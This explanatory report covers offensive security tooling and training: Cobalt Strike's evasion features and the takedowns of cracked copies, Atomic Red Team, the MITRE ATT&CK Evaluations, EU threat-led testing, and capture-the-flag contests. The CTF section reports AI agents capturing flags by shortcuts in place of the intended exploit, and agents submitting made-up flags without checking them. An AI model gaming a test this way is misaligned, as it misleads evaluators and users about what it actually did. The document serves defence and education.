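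Skilled users could evade the signatures even with an old copy. Cobalt Strike 4.4, released in August 2021, let them replace the code that loads Beacon and the code that hides it in memory. Fortra said the hiding feature was meant to defeat content-based signatures. The same release removed a trace in the Sysmon logs that had let defenders recognise Beacon every time it started, though cracked copies of earlier versions still left it. Red teams pay for a tool that can evade detection, so the vendor had a reason to undo defenders' work.

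Mudge had nevertheless advised against building the newest evasion techniques into the product, because defenders would learn to recognise them and the developers would then spend their time replacing them. Fortra deliberately left the default settings easy to recognise and expected customers to add their own techniques. The signatures were therefore most useful against criminals who used Cobalt Strike without modifying it.

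### Finding the servers

Defenders can also look for team servers, which must be reachable over the internet so that Beacon can contact them. Scanning companies send ordinary requests to huge numbers of addresses and record the replies. Each reply contains details such as the order of its header lines, the exact form of an error message and the server's certificate. An analyst with a copy of the team server can run it in a laboratory, note these details and search the scan records for the same combination.

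Many intruders keep Cobalt Strike's default certificates, web addresses or profiles, according to Recorded Future (2021). More advanced intruders customise their copies, but those who change one component often leave the defaults in another. A popular disguise can also become recognisable. The jQuery profile looks like normal web traffic to a casual observer, but Recorded Future can identify it well enough to count the servers that use it.

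*Cracking Cobalt Strike*, by the security company Trellix, describes the company's tracker, which extracts the configuration from the Beacon that a suspected server delivers. This is much stronger evidence than an odd header, because an ordinary web server doesn't deliver a Beacon. Trellix found 12,314 different servers this way over two years, 44% of them in China and 19% in the United States.

Intruders can put other machines, called redirectors, in front of the team server to relay its messages. The DFIR Report points out in a guide for defenders that a scan may then find only a redirector, which the intruder can replace without moving the real server. A scan also can't easily establish whether the person running a team server has permission to attack anyone.

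### A court order and a police operation

Once defenders had a list of servers, they could try to have them shut down. On 31 March 2023, a US federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for healthcare organisations, to disrupt servers running cracked copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that the order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which would help take the servers offline. Compromised computers would then have no server to take commands from.

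Microsoft linked the ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, though the tool may not have been used in every attack. Microsoft also linked cracked copies to the attacks on Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica.

The case included copyright claims, since criminals had altered and misused code belonging to Microsoft and Fortra. Fortra could make its claim because it had never licensed its code to the criminals. Metasploit's owner would struggle to make a similar claim, because Metasploit's open-source licence lets anyone use and modify the program.

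The police operation, called Morpheus, took place from 24 to 28 June 2024. The National Crime Agency led it and Europol (2024) coordinated it, after an investigation that had begun in 2021. Private companies, including Trellix and Spamhaus, helped to find the servers. The two agencies give the same main figures:

- The police flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries. The National Crime Agency adds that they belonged to 129 internet providers.
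- By the end of the week, 593 of them, or 86%, were offline.

Trellix's two-year total was almost 18 times the number of addresses the police flagged. The comparison is rough, because many of the servers Trellix found must have gone offline before June 2024 and some probably belonged to licensed testers. An intruder who lost a server could rent another, and both Microsoft and Europol expected to have to repeat the work.

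In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. ITPro reports that the figure refers to copies observed each day. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domain names. The average time from detecting an unauthorised server to taking it down was now under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

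Fortra made all of these measurements itself, and it had an interest in showing that its product was under control. A count of observed copies also falls when criminals get better at hiding their servers.

### Fewer Beacons in investigations

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, has no such stake in Cobalt Strike's reputation, though Google published the signatures. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the share of its investigations in which it found Beacon. The events in the last column come from the other sources.

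| Year | Investigations with Beacon | Action against cracked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | |
| 2021 | 28% | Version 4.5 with stronger licence controls (December) |
| 2022 | 15% | Google's signatures (November) |
| 2023 | 10% | US court order (March) |
| 2024 | 5% | Police operation (June) |
| 2025 | 2% | |

Beacon's share fell by 80% between 2023 and 2025, the same proportion that Fortra reported for a slightly different period, which makes Fortra's figure more believable. But the share had already almost halved in 2022, before the court order and when Google's signatures were available for only a few weeks of the year. Fortra's new licence controls came at about the right time to contribute, although criminals still had older copies. Intruders may also have started to abandon Cobalt Strike because many security products could recognise it by then.

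The later actions could have sped up the decline. The share fell by a third in 2023, by half in 2024 and by more than half in 2025. It is impossible to tell how much each cause contributed, because there are several causes and only one figure per year. Mandiant's mix of cases also changes from year to year, and an intrusion into a cloud service may not involve Beacon, regardless of how easy it is to get a cracked copy.

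### Sliver, Brute Ratel and intrusions without a framework

When Google published its signatures, Help Net Security noted that some attackers had already switched to other frameworks, including Brute Ratel and DeimosC2. Brute Ratel is a closed commercial product like Cobalt Strike, and it also leaked and circulated on criminal forums. Sliver, another common alternative, is free and open source.

Cobalt Strike is much more prominent in counts of servers than in Mandiant's investigations. In 2025 it accounted for more than half of the control servers that Recorded Future linked to attack tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Metasploit came second with more than 10%. RedGuard, which filters the traffic that reaches a control server, rose from about 2% to 5% and replaced Sliver in fifth place. AdaptixC2, a newer open-source framework, entered the top twenty, while DeimosC2 dropped out.

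Recorded Future attributes the smaller share partly to a slight fall in Cobalt Strike detections and partly to tracking more tools. It also believes that people use most of these tools for both legitimate and malicious purposes, so its count includes authorised tests. Mandiant's figures better show what intruders use against real victims, although they cover only organisations that hired Mandiant.

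By 2026, Sliver had become more common than Cobalt Strike on at least one count. In its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, ranked Sliver first among the control servers it observed. The number of Sliver servers rose by 58%, while the total number of control servers fell by 30% to 14,952. But in September, Recorded Future (2026) still named Cobalt Strike's Beacon among the malware most often associated with what intruders do after exploiting a flaw.

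Attackers' switch to Sliver explains only part of Beacon's decline. The malware that Mandiant saw most often in 2025 appeared in 3.2% of its investigations. If Mandiant counted rival frameworks in the same way, none came close to Beacon's 28% in 2021. Mandiant also reports that criminals and spies now make heavy use of legitimate software and functions built into the victim's systems, because these are harder to detect. Signatures for attack frameworks are of little use against intruders who work this way.

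### Studying an open framework and a restricted one

Trellix complained that Cobalt Strike's previous owner, Strategic Cyber, had licensing restrictions that kept security vendors from buying the tool. Many vendors believed this left them unable to properly study a product they were supposed to detect, while criminals used cracked copies. Trellix sells detection products, so it had a commercial reason to want access, but the complaint is plausible. Strategic Cyber also declined informal requests from private organisations for technical help or records, partly to protect its customers' information.

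Defenders still learned a great deal from captured payloads, live servers and leaked archives. By 2021 they had published many ways to recognise Cobalt Strike, and Google's collection eventually covered a decade of releases. But this work depended on what criminals had used or somebody had uploaded, so a vendor without a licence could not normally analyse a new release on its first day and write a detection rule before the first cracked copy appeared.

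Unlike Cobalt Strike, Sliver is open source, so a defender can download each version as it comes out and study both its traffic and its source code. Recorded Future observes that openness can make remote access trojans (malware for controlling other people's computers) easier to detect, but has probably also led people to create many modified versions. The same is likely true of open frameworks such as Sliver.

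Because Sliver is open source, defenders also lose several advantages they had against Cobalt Strike. Criminals can install the newest version as soon as red teams can, so an old version number doesn't suggest theft. Sliver also has no customer identifier to trace and no vendor with a list of legitimate buyers.

A rule for Sliver can detect the tool but not whether its user has permission. Distinguishing authorised from unauthorised use was already difficult with Cobalt Strike, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Defenders have to check the alert against the time and scope of any test their organisation has agreed to. If it has agreed to none, they should treat the alert as an intrusion.

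## Atomic Red Team and the ATT&CK Evaluations: rehearsing attacks with defenders

A detection rule that works in its author's laboratory may fail on another network. The computers there may not record the event the rule depends on, or the alert may go to a queue nobody reads. Defenders can find such faults by running small, controlled pieces of an attack and checking what happened at each stage. They often choose the pieces from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that MITRE introduced in 2015.

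### Tactics, techniques and procedures

ATT&CK sorts behaviour by level of detail. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting hold of passwords. A technique is a general way of achieving it, and a procedure is what one particular intruder did. In the Confluence case, the tactic was credential access, the technique was credential dumping, and the procedure was running Mimikatz to read the memory of lsass. Version 11 of the catalogue for company networks had 14 tactics and 191 techniques, according to Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*

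MITRE adds a behaviour to ATT&CK only after analysts have repeatedly verified it in real attacks, so the catalogue can lag behind new methods. Because the entries come from real attacks, defenders could have compiled much of ATT&CK even if nobody had ever published an attack tool. Public tools make the behaviours easier to reproduce.

Atomic Red Team, which the security company Red Canary released in 2017, is a free library of tests that reproduce attackers' actions. Red Canary files each test under an ATT&CK technique. A test is usually a few commands and takes less than five minutes to run, according to Red Canary's *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools*. Some tests run a public attack tool such as Mimikatz, while others get the same result with programs that administrators use every day. The library's main purpose is to check whether a defender's monitoring records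 the activity, as Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team* (2024) explains. Penetration testers also use it as a list of methods they might otherwise forget, Hagen writes in *Explore the new Atomic Red Team website*.

MITRE's free program Caldera automates longer sequences of attack steps. The user installs a small agent on the test machines and chooses the steps, which Caldera runs in order. It can use information found in one step, such as a username, in the next. An atomic test is enough to check a single rule, but a sequence also tests whether analysts recognize that several alerts belong to one intrusion.

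Publishing these tests probably gives attackers little, since most repeat what intruders already do. But it has a drawback for defenders, because a product can pass a public test by recognising the test itself. A signature for a file name in Atomic Red Team would raise an alert whenever a customer ran the test, but would miss an intruder who used the same technique with a different file name.

### One exercise, from test to repair

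Suppose a hospital's red and blue teams want to know whether they would notice someone stealing passwords from lsass. They agree on a laptop, an hour and a test account.

1. The red team uses a Microsoft diagnostic program to copy the memory of lsass to a file, and writes down the exact time.
2. The blue team searches the laptop's logs for that minute. Sysmon recorded the program opening lsass, and the entry reached the hospital's central log system.
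3. No alert appeared. The hospital's only rule for this technique matches a file called mimikatz.exe.
4. The blue team writes a rule for any program that opens lsass with permission to read its memory, then runs the rule on last month's logs. It would have raised 400 alerts, nearly all of them from the hospital's antivirus product. The team excludes that product, and three alerts remain.
5. The red team repeats the test. This time an alert appears, but the analyst on duty leaves it for six hours because the system ranked it as minor. The teams raise its rank and write down what the analyst should do on seeing it.
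6. The red team tries again a few days later without telling the analyst when, and uses Mimikatz to check that the rule does not depend on the diagnostic program.

The hospital might have learned from an ordinary penetration test only that the testers obtained passwords. Here the teams found two faults, one in the rule and one in the handling of the alert, and they would have missed the second if they had stopped when the alert appeared. If the antivirus product had blocked the copying at the start, that would have been a good result, but it would have left the rule untested. The teams might then have repeated the test on an isolated machine with blocking turned off.

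### Twenty techniques, three different scores

The hospital then tests 20 techniques, fixes what it can and runs the same tests again. The numbers are invented.

| Result | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 16 | 19 |
| Logged and raised an alert | 9 | 15 |
| Raised an alert that an analyst investigated | 5 | 6 |

After the first run, the hospital could truthfully describe its detection as 80%, 45% or 25%. The counts also show what to fix. Four techniques left no log entry, so no rule could have caught them until somebody turned on the right logging. Seven were logged but had no working rule. Four raised alerts that nobody opened, which more rules would not have fixed.

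Between the runs, the blue team turned on more logging and got six more techniques to raise alerts, but analysts investigated only one more because of the number of false alarms. Suppose the analysts can investigate 50 alerts a day and cannot tell in advance which ones matter. Before the changes, the system raised 90 alerts a day, so each had a 56% chance of being investigated, and analysts would investigate about 5 of the 9 techniques that raised alerts. The new rules increased the total to 125 alerts a day, which lowered the chance to 40%, or 6 of 15 techniques. If the blue team could cut the total to 75 without losing any real alerts, analysts would investigate about 10 of the 15.

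Real organisations vary as much as the invented counts do. CISA's red teams took over the networks of two critical infrastructure organisations, and only one security team detected and contained the initial break-in (The Hacker News, 2026, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*). Picus, which sells simulated attacks, found that defences were improving but gaps in detection persisted (Underhill, 2026, *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*).

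### MITRE tests the products

Most organisations buy their detection rules as part of an endpoint detection product, which monitors laptops and servers and raises alerts. MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations test these products by imitating a real group's intrusion from start to finish. Vendors take part voluntarily. The programme began in 2018, according to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), though some press accounts date it to 2019. In the first round, testers used Cobalt Strike and PowerShell Empire to imitate APT3, a spying group that researchers link to China. Later rounds imitated the Russian group APT29 and the criminal group FIN7.

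Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that MITRE's analysts first choose a group to imitate and reconstruct its methods from public reports and malware samples. Developers then write tools that behave like the group's own and build a victim network to attack. Other specialists work out what traces each step should leave, to establish what a product could have detected. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), MITRE runs the attacks with Caldera.

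The testers grade the product's response to each small step of the attack. If the product only recorded the event, the grade is telemetry, which corresponds to "logged" in the hospital's table. A general detection flags the event as suspicious, a tactic detection also identifies the attacker's goal, and a technique detection identifies how the attacker pursued it. Sophos notes that these three grades make up a product's analytic coverage. A looser measure, visibility, also includes telemetry. The testers can also note, for example, that a detection came late or that the vendor changed the product's settings during the test.

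### Why every vendor can claim success

MITRE publishes the results but does not rank the products, so each vendor can choose the measure that suits it. Suppose an attack has ten steps. One product records all ten but flags only four. Another misses two and correctly names the technique in the other eight. A third does poorly on both measures but blocks the attack early in a separate protection test. The first vendor can truthfully advertise complete visibility, the second the best analytic coverage, and the third the best protection.

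Palo Alto Networks reported technique detections for 100% of steps in both the 2023 and 2024 rounds of the ATT&CK Evaluations, and Sophos announced "zero misses" in 2025. Virkud and colleagues found 12 vendors that advertised their results in the evaluations. They criticised the vendor Cynet for implying in a blog post that its high percentages in the 2022 round were a good measure of how well its product worked.

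Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, advised buyers not to trust vendors' claims of 100%. SecurityWeek quoted her as saying that a vendor making such a claim had probably shown only its flattering results, used settings no real customer could tolerate, or treated the test as a competition instead of a chance to improve.

Vendors also know roughly what they will be tested on. MITRE Engenuity (2024), the foundation that then ran the programme, announced in its call for participants that the next round would cover ransomware and North Korean attacks on Macs. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that vendors could use both the preparation and the results to upgrade their products. If they do, their customers benefit even when the published scores are useless for comparing products. But a high score after months of preparation for a known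 type of attacker is weak evidence of how a product would perform against an unexpected one.

### Counting the false alarms

A product that raised an alert for every event on a computer would detect every step of an attack. It would lose no points for visibility or analytic coverage, although the analysts using it would be worse off than the hospital's.

MITRE addressed this in the 2024 round by adding harmless background activity to the test. It also began reporting on efficiency, including true and false positives, as it announced that January (MITRE, 2024). According to Vishal Santharam, a product manager at the software company ManageEngine, MITRE also started recording how many alerts each product raised, which vendors find hard to keep down. In 2025 MITRE changed the detection test again to favour alerts that give an analyst enough context to act.

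These changes made the evaluations more useful and harder to do well in. They may also have made the evaluations less attractive to vendors, who can no longer improve their scores just by alerting on more events.

### The vendors that left

About 30 vendors took part in 2022 and again in 2023. Only 19 did so in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Three of the best-known names were missing in 2025:

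- Microsoft withdrew on 13 June. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that this would let the company focus on its own security programme and on new product features. It had used its previous results in advertising only six months earlier.
- SentinelOne (2025) withdrew in September, and said it wanted its engineers to concentrate on work for customers.
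- Palo Alto Networks withdrew the same day with a similar explanation, after six years in the programme.

Clancy agreed that taking part takes up a lot of vendors' staff time. Clancy said that MITRE tries to make the test harder every year and that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE had also let lapse a yearly forum where it agreed the test's aims with vendors, which Clancy promised to revive for 2026.

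Igal Gofman, a CrowdStrike director who used to work at Microsoft, was harsher. He called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security, but he still thought testing products against attackers' techniques was worthwhile. CrowdStrike took part in 2025, so his criticism was not an excuse for staying away.

MITRE (2025) published the results of that round on 10 December. One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access, and was MITRE's first test of attacks within cloud services. The other imitated the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* suggests that the missing vendors prioritized their own product work, partly because of the economy and changes in the market.

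Palo Alto Networks has since joined a different test, PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs. PIVOT also includes CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom, and will publish its results in January 2027, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). SE Labs follows each attack to its end and separates products that only noticed it from products that stopped it before it could do much harm. That should make it harder to advertise telemetry as success. Palo Alto Networks' return to outside testing within a year suggests that it objected at least partly to MITRE's test and not only to the cost of being tested.

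### What half of ATT&CK means

Many buyers judge a product by its coverage, the share of ATT&CK techniques for which it has at least one rule. Virkud and colleagues examined the October 2022 rules of three commercial products and of Sigma, the free collection.

| Rules | Number with ATT&CK labels | Techniques covered | Covered by a high-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | no risk scores |
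| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% | not compared here |

The last column counts only rules whose alerts the vendor rated as high-risk or worse. Analysts with too many alerts would probably open these first, so about half of the advertised coverage comes from rules whose alerts they may never open.

Of the 191 techniques, 53 were not covered by any commercial product. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and found that the known detection methods for 21 of them work badly, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others take place outside what the product monitors, for example when an attacker studies a company's employees on social media. Writing rules for these techniques anyway would raise a vendor's coverage but make its product worse.

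The labels are also unreliable. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, for which at least two products had dedicated rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses, but Elastic labels the activity as command and control and Splunk labels it as data theft. Both labels are reasonable because many techniques rely on the same basic operations, but an analyst could reach a different conclusion about the same intruder depending on which product the company had bought.

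### Covering a technique and catching an attack

A coverage figure counts techniques, even if a rule detects only one of the procedures attackers use to carry out a technique. Carbon Black has a rule, labelled Indicator Removal, that raises an alert when someone clears a computer's logs with wevtutil, a Windows utility. That technique includes every way of destroying evidence, so an intruder who deletes the log files by another method has used the same technique but would not trigger the rule. One of Elastic's rules covers a technique for smuggling data out of a network, but it matches only mail traffic on one unusual port.

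In its guidance, MITRE warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, and not to assume that detecting one method of performing it is enough. But a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage to mean that they were 90% secure.

Low coverage can also be better than it sounds, because a defender may need to catch only one step. If an intrusion uses six techniques and each has an independent 50% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. In practice the chances are not independent, since an intruder who owns a copy of the product can choose procedures that it misses.

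Virkud and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK is useful for explaining an attack but a poor measure of how well a product detects one. They studied the rules without running any attacks, so they cannot say which product would have caught more. The hospital's exercise provides better evidence on a narrower question, because the teams know which procedure they ran and what happened afterwards.

### Compulsory purple teaming in European finance

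The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target each firm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the rules for these tests. The law firm Jones Day's *EU Standards for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2025) describes the rules as binding for every phase of a test.

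They apply to banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, the largest insurers and payment companies, leading stock exchanges and similar firms. A payment company, for example, qualifies if it handled more than €150 billion in payments in each of the previous two years. National or EU authorities can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test, and can add others.

A small control team inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from the blue team, because people who expected an attack would be unusually alert. An outside company studies who might attack the firm and proposes scenarios, and the control team picks at least three. The red team then attacks the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that it can still test the later stages of the attack.

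After the attack, the control team tells the blue team what happened, and the testers and the blue team each write a report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams must replay what each of them did. The firm must also hold a purple-team exercise on subjects that both teams choose, including anything the testers could not try during the attack. While the attack is under way, the firm may use purple teaming only as a last resort, when the test could not otherwise continue.

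The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework was the model for this procedure, and the bank revised the framework in 2025 to match the new rules. Firms can follow TIBER-EU as long as they also meet the regulation's requirements.

The firm must give the authorities a plan for every weakness found, naming the cause, the repair, the people responsible and the expected completion date. The regulation sets no deadline for the repairs, but a supervisor will have read the plan. Ordinary customers of penetration-testing companies have no such oversight, and many evidently ignore the reports they receive.

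It is too early to tell how much the compulsory exercises improve detection. The regulation took effect on 8 July 2025. A firm that uses all the time allowed for preparation and reporting needs about 60 weeks, even with the shortest permitted attack, not counting the time authorities take to give their approvals. A firm notified on the first day could therefore have submitted its repair plan as late as September 2026.

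## Capture-the-flag contests: attack practice as training

A purple-team exercise needs people who know how to break into a computer, but practising on other people's computers without permission is a crime in most countries. Capture-the-flag contests (CTFs) give players systems they are allowed to attack, and schools, universities and companies use the contests for training. Since 2025, AI agents have solved so many of the puzzles that a high score is no longer reliable evidence of a player's skill.

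### From clue to flag

CTFs come in two main formats, Jeopardy and attack-defence, and some contests mix them, according to ACTION Institute's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026). A Jeopardy contest offers a board of separate puzzles. Each puzzle hides a flag, a short piece of text that the player copies into the scoring site for points. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs its own copy of the same flawed server. Each team has to keep its server working and repair its flaws while exploiting the same flaws on other teams' servers to steal their flags.

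An easy Jeopardy puzzle might be a fictional bakery's website with the clue "We keep the secret recipe one shelf above the menu."

1. The player opens the menu and sees that the page's address ends in "page=menu.txt".
2. The player changes this to "page=cake.txt", a file that probably doesn't exist. The site replies that it cannot open "/site/pages/cake.txt". Evidently the program looks in the folder "pages" for whatever name a visitor sends.
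3. In a file path, two dots mean the folder above the current one. The player tries "page=../recipe.txt".
4. The site returns the recipe, which contains the flag.

The player has learned to trigger an error and draw conclusions from it, and has seen what can happen when a program uses a name sent from outside without checking it. Real products have the same kind of flaw. A defender also needs to know how to repair the program and how to recognise the request in the server's log, but the puzzle gives no points for either. Attack-defence contests do reward repairs, because a team that leaves the flaw open keeps losing flags.

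### From DEF CON to the classroom

DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, has held a CTF since 1996. The University of California, Santa Barbara started its own contest, iCTF, as an internal exercise in 2001 and opened it to other sites in 2003. Carnegie Mellon University launched picoCTF, a contest for school students, in 2013. *INI Students and Alumni Propel Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team* (Cunningham and Lybrand, 2025) reported that the university's own team had won DEF CON's contest nine times in 13 years by 2025.

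In its early years picoCTF closed after 10 to 14 days, and players lost access to the puzzles. The 2019 contest had 39,349 participants, according to *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the institute that runs picoCTF. The organisers left that year's site open after the contest, and by the time it closed in late 2020 it had 115,879 registered users and 2,227 classrooms set up by teachers. Evidently, many more people wanted the exercises than the contest. The puzzles have been available all year since then, and the platform now has more than a million users. Companies such as Hack The Box offer commercial practice ranges, which are collections of deliberately vulnerable machines that customers can attack whenever they like.

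Public attack tools make such exercises easier to build and more realistic. An organiser can install an old version of a product with a known flaw, and players can look up the flaw's CVE, find a proof of concept and run it, perhaps through Metasploit. Players have long used scanners and collections of public exploits in contests. Kearns and colleagues point out that these tools speed up individual steps, but a person still has to decide what to try. Organisers also limit how the tools may be used. In 2026 picoCTF disqualified some participants after automated programs scanned its systems or flooded it with wrong answers.

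### Enjoyment, scores and performance at work

Players enjoy many of the puzzles. In 2026, between 93% and 96% of ratings for picoCTF's four new blockchain security puzzles were positive, though the hardest ones mostly attracted people who already knew and liked the subject.

Some evidence suggests that players' scores improve. Of 800 people who entered picoCTF in both 2021 and 2022, 84% placed higher relative to the field the second time. But the figure has no comparison group, and people who return for a second year are probably keener than those who don't. They may also have learned their skills elsewhere.

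*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) calls CTF tasks "widely recognized as an effective tool for cybersecurity education". The study recruited 22 university students and analysed the sessions of 17, but it examined biases in how they approached the tasks, not how much they learned. The wide recognition it describes is a shared opinion rather than a measured result, like Cable and Black's consensus about open tools.

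There is very little evidence that CTF players later do better defensive work, and it is mostly anecdotal. Some champions have gone on to build defences. Theori, a finalist in a contest for automatic repair systems run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had won the DEF CON finals eight times, according to DARPA. But people that talented might have done as well without CTFs. A good test would be to train two groups for the same number of hours, one with CTFs and one with ordinary laboratory exercises, and months later ask both to find an intrusion in unfamiliar logs.

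### Puzzles as tests for AI

A flag is either right or wrong, so a program can mark thousands of attempts without an expert. The puzzles also range in difficulty and often come with human results for comparison. AI researchers therefore turned old contests into tests for AI models. One of these, NYU CTF Bench, reuses qualifying and final rounds from 2017 to 2023 (*CTFusion*, 2026). Puzzles can also be used to train models. A model tries many approaches, a program checks each flag, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to a correct one.

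The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of CTF tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level ones. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Results rose again in May 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports on a set of self-contained tasks, six of which were estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process. The set had become too easy to measure the best models' abilities. By July, the testing company Irregular had released a harder benchmark in which models must take control of machines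 and reach a restricted network, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

A model can capture a flag without carrying out the intended attack. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined six models on four sets of puzzles and separated genuine exploitation from shortcuts. In the bakery puzzle, a shortcut might be finding a copy of the flag that the organisers left in the wrong place. For the median model, 86% of captured flags came from genuine exploitation on one set, but only 62% did on the widely used Cybench.

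Even a genuine solution demonstrates only one skill at a time, in a system that nobody is defending. AISI also uses larger simulated networks, and the newer Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on one of them in six of ten attempts. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. But these networks had no active defenders either, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. The results therefore show that it can break into weakly protected networks, but not whether it could do so unnoticed.

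### Contests with AI players

In an April 2025 contest on Hack The Box, five of eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best finished just outside the top 20 among 403 human teams. In the company's contest that November, human teams and AI-assisted teams worked on the same 36 puzzles. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that the assisted teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best assisted teams were three to four times as fast. One human team was the only team to solve all 36 puzzles, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

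In picoCTF the change came suddenly in 2026. Kearns and colleagues compared the results with those of earlier years:

| Year | Hard puzzles solved by teams ranked 6th to 50th | Points between 1st and 50th place |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 |

All of the top 50 teams solved every puzzle, so only speed separated them. Half of the US middle and high school teams solved at least one hard puzzle, up from about a fifth the year before. The median time before anyone solved a given hard puzzle fell from about 40 minutes to five.

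AI is the most plausible explanation, although the platform can't detect which tools people use. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solutions from weaker players, but in 2026 strong teams solved new puzzles as soon as the contest opened. The organisers also say the puzzles were no easier than before.

It is less certain that players are learning less. Among 3,824 people whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% improved their position relative to other players, compared with 84% of the earlier group. Kearns and colleagues suspect that some let AI do the work and did not develop the skill themselves. But players can learn and still fall in the rankings if newcomers arrive with better tools. The earlier group was also measured in an unusual year, because picoCTF had expanded its beginners' track in 2022. The researchers think the gap is too large to be explained by stronger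 competition alone, but they have no test of what players can do unaided.

Some players clearly did not know what their agents were doing. Several agents found made-up flags in online collections that claimed to hold the answers, then submitted them without checking. These players protested when picoCTF disqualified them, and some asked the organisers to get the false collections taken down.

AI has done less well at defending a network against people. In a 2026 US college contest, student teams of eight and a team of up to 32 Anthropic agents each defended a network against human attackers. The agents came seventh out of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). This is a single event, but it is closer to defenders' daily work than a board of puzzles.

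### Bans, separate scoreboards and a divided community

Organisers disagree about how much AI to allow, and most of the new rules depend on players' honesty.

- UMassCTF (2026) added an "Old Fashioned" division with the same puzzles. Players there may ask a chatbot questions or have it help with a script, but may not hand an agent the whole puzzle. The division offers no prizes, to remove a reason to cheat.
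- LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans language models entirely, even for completing code, because a total ban is easier to understand than a partial one. Its organisers admit that they can't enforce it.
- HFCTF, a Canadian contest, had separate scoreboards in 2026, and twice as many players chose the one without AI. Its team leader, dax (2026), in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed*, wrote that players liked the arrangement, but that organisers sometimes had to question teams they suspected of cheating.

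*Skill or Shortcut?* suggests moving serious competition to classrooms and clubs, where people can see each other work, and asking players to explain their solutions. In March 2026, iCTF instead added challenges about AI agents, according to ACTION Institute's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026).

*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), by a player who competed in leading international teams until the end of 2025, takes the most pessimistic view. It argues that online contests now reward whoever can pay to run the most agents. The player also thinks beginners suffer because they no longer see themselves climb the scoreboard and feel pushed to use AI before they have learned the basics. The essay still recommends practice platforms such as Hack The Box and picoCTF's permanent collection, where nobody gains much by cheating.

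Other players are more relaxed about AI. In a survey after the 2026 Ph0wn contest, quoted in *CTFs and AI*, 80% held no grudge against it. That group included 30% who wanted to take their time and learn from a few puzzles, with or without AI. Surveys like this leave out anyone who has already given up on contests.

The two views are compatible. A puzzle can still teach someone who works through it, even if an agent could have solved it in minutes. But an employer can no longer treat a high rank in an open online contest as good evidence of a person's skill.

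### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has used contests to encourage automatic defence since its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which programs competed without human help. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, added language models. Its organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and each team's system had to find and patch them on its own. The contest rewarded teams for repairing flaws, which ordinary Jeopardy puzzles do not.

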